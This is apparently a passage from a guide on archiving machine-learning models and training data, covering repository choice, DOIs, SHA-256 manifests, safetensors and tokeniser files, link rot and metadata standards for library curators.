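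Libraries differ in how long they promise to keep data. In the Association of Research Libraries' *SPEC Kit 354*, an older survey, one library guaranteed five years, another guaranteed ten years followed by a review, and a third made no commitment on time. The team should therefore get the retention period in writing. It should also check that the service is an archive, because universities offer working storage under similar names. Researchers at the University of Leeds get 1 TB of research storage free, according to its *Research Storage Pricing Update* (2026), but readers elsewhere need a public page and a DOI.

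A computing centre may be the only affordable place for tens of terabytes, especially if the files are already there, but outsiders usually need an account. Tape storage suits a second copy that people seldom open. ACDGuide's *Use case*, part of a guide for Australian climate researchers, recommends that publishers keep a copy of all published data, even data with errors. It suggests the tape store at Australia's national computing centre for withdrawn versions.

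Specialist collections are better at helping people run a model. The BioImage Model Zoo, for example, collects microscopy models and requires sample inputs with the outputs each model should produce, so a reader can tell within minutes whether a downloaded model works. Such collections rarely have room for optimiser values or hundreds of checkpoints, so they complement an archive rather than replace it.

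### Splitting the deposit

The small files allow the most checking for their size, so they belong in the repository with the strongest retention promise. Large weights can go elsewhere if the two deposits identify each other precisely:

1. Reserve a DOI for the main record before publishing it, so that the other deposits can cite it.
2. Upload the large weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, in files of under 200 GB, and create a DOI for that exact revision.
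3. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of every file and list it in a manifest, along with the file's location.
4. Publish the main record with the manifest, code, logs, tables and, if they fit, the weights behind the reported numbers.
5. Link the records in both directions. Figshare uses the standard labels of DataCite, the organisation that registers many research DOIs, such as "IsSupplementTo" for a link from a dataset to its paper.
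6. Ask somebody outside the team to download the files using only the links in the paper, recalculate the hashes and run the evaluation.

The DOI in step 2 also protects the files. Hugging Face's *You can now delete a model from the website!* warns that an owner can permanently delete a model. According to Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, once a revision has a DOI, the owner can't delete, rename or hide the repository without help from staff. This prevents accidents, but staff can agree to remove the DOI.

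A paper should cite the DOI of a particular version. SciLifeLab Serve, a Swedish service for sharing models, issues a DOI for each version and a general DOI that always leads to the latest one. Someone who follows the general DOI in five years may find different weights from those tested in the paper.

The team should also publish its own hashes, even if the repository calculates some. Zenodo uses MD5, an older hash that detects accidental damage well, but an attacker can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Dryad's *What we do* describes a stronger system that stores a SHA-256 hash for every file and checks each file against its hash about every 60 days.

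In the 7-billion-parameter example, the averaged model used for the reported scores and its five source checkpoints total 84 GB, which fits in two Zenodo records. If every other copy disappeared, a reader could still re-evaluate the model and confirm that the team had averaged the weights correctly.

Licences can also force a team to split its files between repositories. Dryad releases all data under CC0, which waives the owner's rights, and its *Good data practices* rules out files under licences such as MIT or CC BY. This excludes weights fine-tuned from a model whose licence sets conditions. According to Dryad's *Uploading files*, authors can send code to Zenodo under a different licence when they submit their data to Dryad.

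### File formats and tokenisers

Repositories mostly promise to preserve files and leave depositors to make them usable. Dryad makes "no promises of usability and understandability" over time. The choice of format therefore matters most at the start.

Many older checkpoints are in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and loading the file runs them, so a malicious checkpoint can run any program on the reader's computer. Pickle files may also stop loading over time, because their instructions may refer to code that a later version of a library has renamed or removed. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default does not load pickle files that use anything outside an approved list. This makes loading safer, but some old checkpoints no longer open unless the reader changes a setting.

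A safetensors file begins with a text header that gives the name, number format, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. Loading it runs no code, and a programmer could write a new reader from a short description of the format. Safetensors holds only arrays and short text notes, so the team should save the rest of the training state, such as the step count and the position in the data, in a plain text format such as JSON.

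Converting a checkpoint to safetensors leaves the weights unchanged but changes the file's hash, so the team should convert first, repeat the evaluation with the converted files and only then calculate the hashes. Archives may also convert files later. NERC EDS reserves the right to change formats to keep data readable, while Reading converts files where necessary but also retains the original bits. Keeping the original is safer for weights, because a reader can still check it against its published hash.

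A language model also needs its tokeniser. The model receives text as numbers, and the number 500 may stand for a common word in one tokeniser and part of a chemical name in another. A completely different tokeniser produces nonsense, so the mistake is easy to notice, but a slightly different version may only lower the scores, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the published result was false. The archive should contain the vocabulary, the rules for splitting text, the special markers and the prompt template. It should also include a sample sentence with its token numbers and the model's output, so that a reader can check them all at once.

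### Changed revisions, dead links and old software

A file can change while its name stays the same. An example in Hugging Face's documentation shows a weight file added in November 2022 and replaced in April 2024. Both versions have the same name and exactly the same size, about 440 MB, but different hashes. The update only renamed some of the arrays, but a reader who compared names and sizes would not have noticed it. A link to a specific revision solves this until the owner "squashes" the repository, which permanently deletes its history and the old versions of large files.

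A model's name is even less reliable. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tests ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. The results tables list Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but according to the text, both are community versions with altered refusal behaviour. Anyone who chose a download from the tables would probably get the official models and test different weights.

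Compressed models are even harder to trace. A reader who has only a 4-bit version can't restore the original weights or match the file to them by hash. If the compression settings are available, the reader can compress each candidate revision and compare the results. Without them, it may be impossible to tell which revision the file came from. Archiving a one-line record of the original's revision and hash, the compression program and its settings prevents this problem.

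Links fail when services close. Papers with Code, a website owned by Meta, linked papers to their code and to tables of benchmark results until it shut down in July 2025. Most of the code survived because it was on GitHub, and copies of the site's database survived because the site had offered it for download. But readers lost the working links between papers, code and results. Neptune's closure did more damage because the company deleted the logs themselves.

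A DOI reduces the risk of a dead link but does not guarantee that the files will stay available. DataCite's *DOI Persistence* states that nobody can delete a DOI, and ACDGuide's *General principles of data retirement* describes a duty to maintain the DOI's web page indefinitely, even after the data are gone. A reader who follows the link may therefore find only an explanation of why the weights are missing. Only a second copy in another institution's storage protects against losing the files.

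Software usually stops working before the files decay. A list of exact package versions helps only while the package servers still offer them. A container image avoids this problem, but the team should deposit it as a file, because online registries also delete old images. Even then, programs from 2026 may not run on the GPUs of 2036. A short evaluation script that runs on an ordinary CPU is slower but likely to last longer, especially if the team also deposits a written description of the model's structure.

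### What library curators need

University librarians will receive some of these deposits. Labou, Pennington and colleagues (2024) write in *Toward Enhanced Reusability* that data curators have lacked clear and consistent guidance on machine learning. The paper defines a machine-learning deposit as the data, code, model and documentation together. These parts often end up on different platforms, so curators need identifiers and links to see which ones belong together.

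Labou and colleagues compared the descriptive fields in eight repositories, using records from December 2021. The general repositories, such as Zenodo and Dryad, were good at recording identifiers, citations, licences and related works. The specialist ones, such as OpenML and Kaggle, were better at describing the machine learning, for example the task and the number of examples. Six of the eight provided permanent identifiers and five recorded checksums, but only one had a field for the steps used to prepare the data. Some of these details will have changed since, but a team still can't rely on a repository's form to cover everything a checker needs.

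Several groups have proposed standard descriptions, and SciLifeLab Serve notes that no single one has won general acceptance.

| Proposal | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Model card | A structured text about a model's purpose, training, performance and limits |
| FAIR4ML | Machine-readable fields for a model, including its training data and the model it was fine-tuned from |
| Model Openness Framework | A list of 17 components to release, with suitable licences for each |

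FAIR4ML comes from a group in the Research Data Alliance and extends schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already use. It is the most useful of the three for tracing where a model came from, because software can follow a chain of fine-tuned models from one record to the next. Many teams forget licences. The Model Openness Framework recommends an open-source licence such as MIT for code and a data licence, CDLA-Permissive-2.0, for weights. SciLifeLab Serve's list of components omits training logs and full training states, so a team could complete it without saving what a partial replay needs.

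### Restricted files and hashes alone

The general repositories are poor places for files that can't be public. Dryad accepts only open data. Zenodo has restricted and closed records but advises against using them for confidential data, because it stores the files unencrypted and its staff can view them under certain conditions. Its help page *Element 4* says sensitive datasets should never go on Zenodo. Patient records, or weights that might reveal them, belong in a secure institutional service that approves each user. The public record can still describe the files.

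An embargo works better for files that the team isn't ready to release. Figshare can hide the files until a chosen date while showing the description. The University of Adelaide's *Figshare Support* also describes a permanent embargo, which gives unreleased files a public record.

If the team won't deposit a file anywhere, it can publish the hash alone, which reveals almost nothing about a large weight file. A dated hash shows that the team had that exact file by that date. Suppose a company keeps its weights secret and lets an auditor test them three years later. If their hash matches the published one, the auditor knows that the company has not substituted a better model.

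If a short file contains only a yes-or-no answer or a person's date of birth, anyone can hash every possibility and find the match. The team should add a long random string to such a file before hashing it, and keep the string secret until it releases the file.

Depositing a hash is much weaker than depositing the file itself under restricted access with an independent institution. A hash can't be used to recover a lost file or to test a model, and the owner can later refuse to produce the file.

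### A deposit manifest for one run

The manifest below covers the 7-billion-parameter run. Its hashes are invented and shortened from the usual 64 characters to eight. For a group of files, it gives the hash of a text file that lists each file's hash. The paper should print the manifest's hash so that readers can detect a change to any file in the archive.

The manifest also includes the data for the four short stretches that a checker can replay. Each stretch covers 4 billion tokens, or 16 GB at 4 bytes per token, so all four take up 64 GB, compared with 8 TB for the full training data.

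| File or group | Size | SHA-256 | Purpose | Where | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| README, licences and model description | 1 MB | 7c1e90ab | Explains the archive | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
| Training and evaluation code | 5 MB | e24b07d3 | All checks | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
| Container image | 10 GB | 19fa6c58 | Runs the code | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
| Tokeniser, settings and sample output | 5 MB | b803d2f1 | Re-evaluation | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
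| Run table and test predictions | 0.6 MB | 4d95ee07 | Re-analysis | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
| Full text of test answers | 40 MB | a6702c9e | Rescoring | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
| Training log and dated notes | 80 MB | 0fb831c4 | Checks the run's history | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
| Data manifest and order | 100 MB | c95d1a76 | Identifies every batch | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
| Averaged model and its five sources | 84 GB | 52e7f40b | Re-evaluation of reported scores | Zenodo | Indefinitely |
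| Starting and early weights | 210 GB | 8ab66d19 | Study of early training | Hugging Face | 10 years, then review |
| Other evenly spaced weights | 630 GB | f13c859a | Study of later training | Hugging Face | 10 years, then review |
| Additions for five full training states | 420 GB | 6e08b7d2 | Partial replay | Hugging Face | 10 years, then review |
| Comparison weights | 56 GB | 31d4cf85 | Partial replay | Hugging Face | 10 years, then review |
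| Data for four replay stretches | 64 GB | d7a9025c | Partial replay | Hugging Face | 10 years, then review |
| Remaining training data | 8 TB | 9b5ef613 | Retraining | Team's storage, hash only in public | 10 years, then review |

The Zenodo files take up about 94 GB in three records. If Hugging Face removed the files it hosts, readers could still do re-analysis and re-evaluation but not partial replay. Keeping a second copy of those files in Google Cloud's Archive class for ten years would cost about $190.
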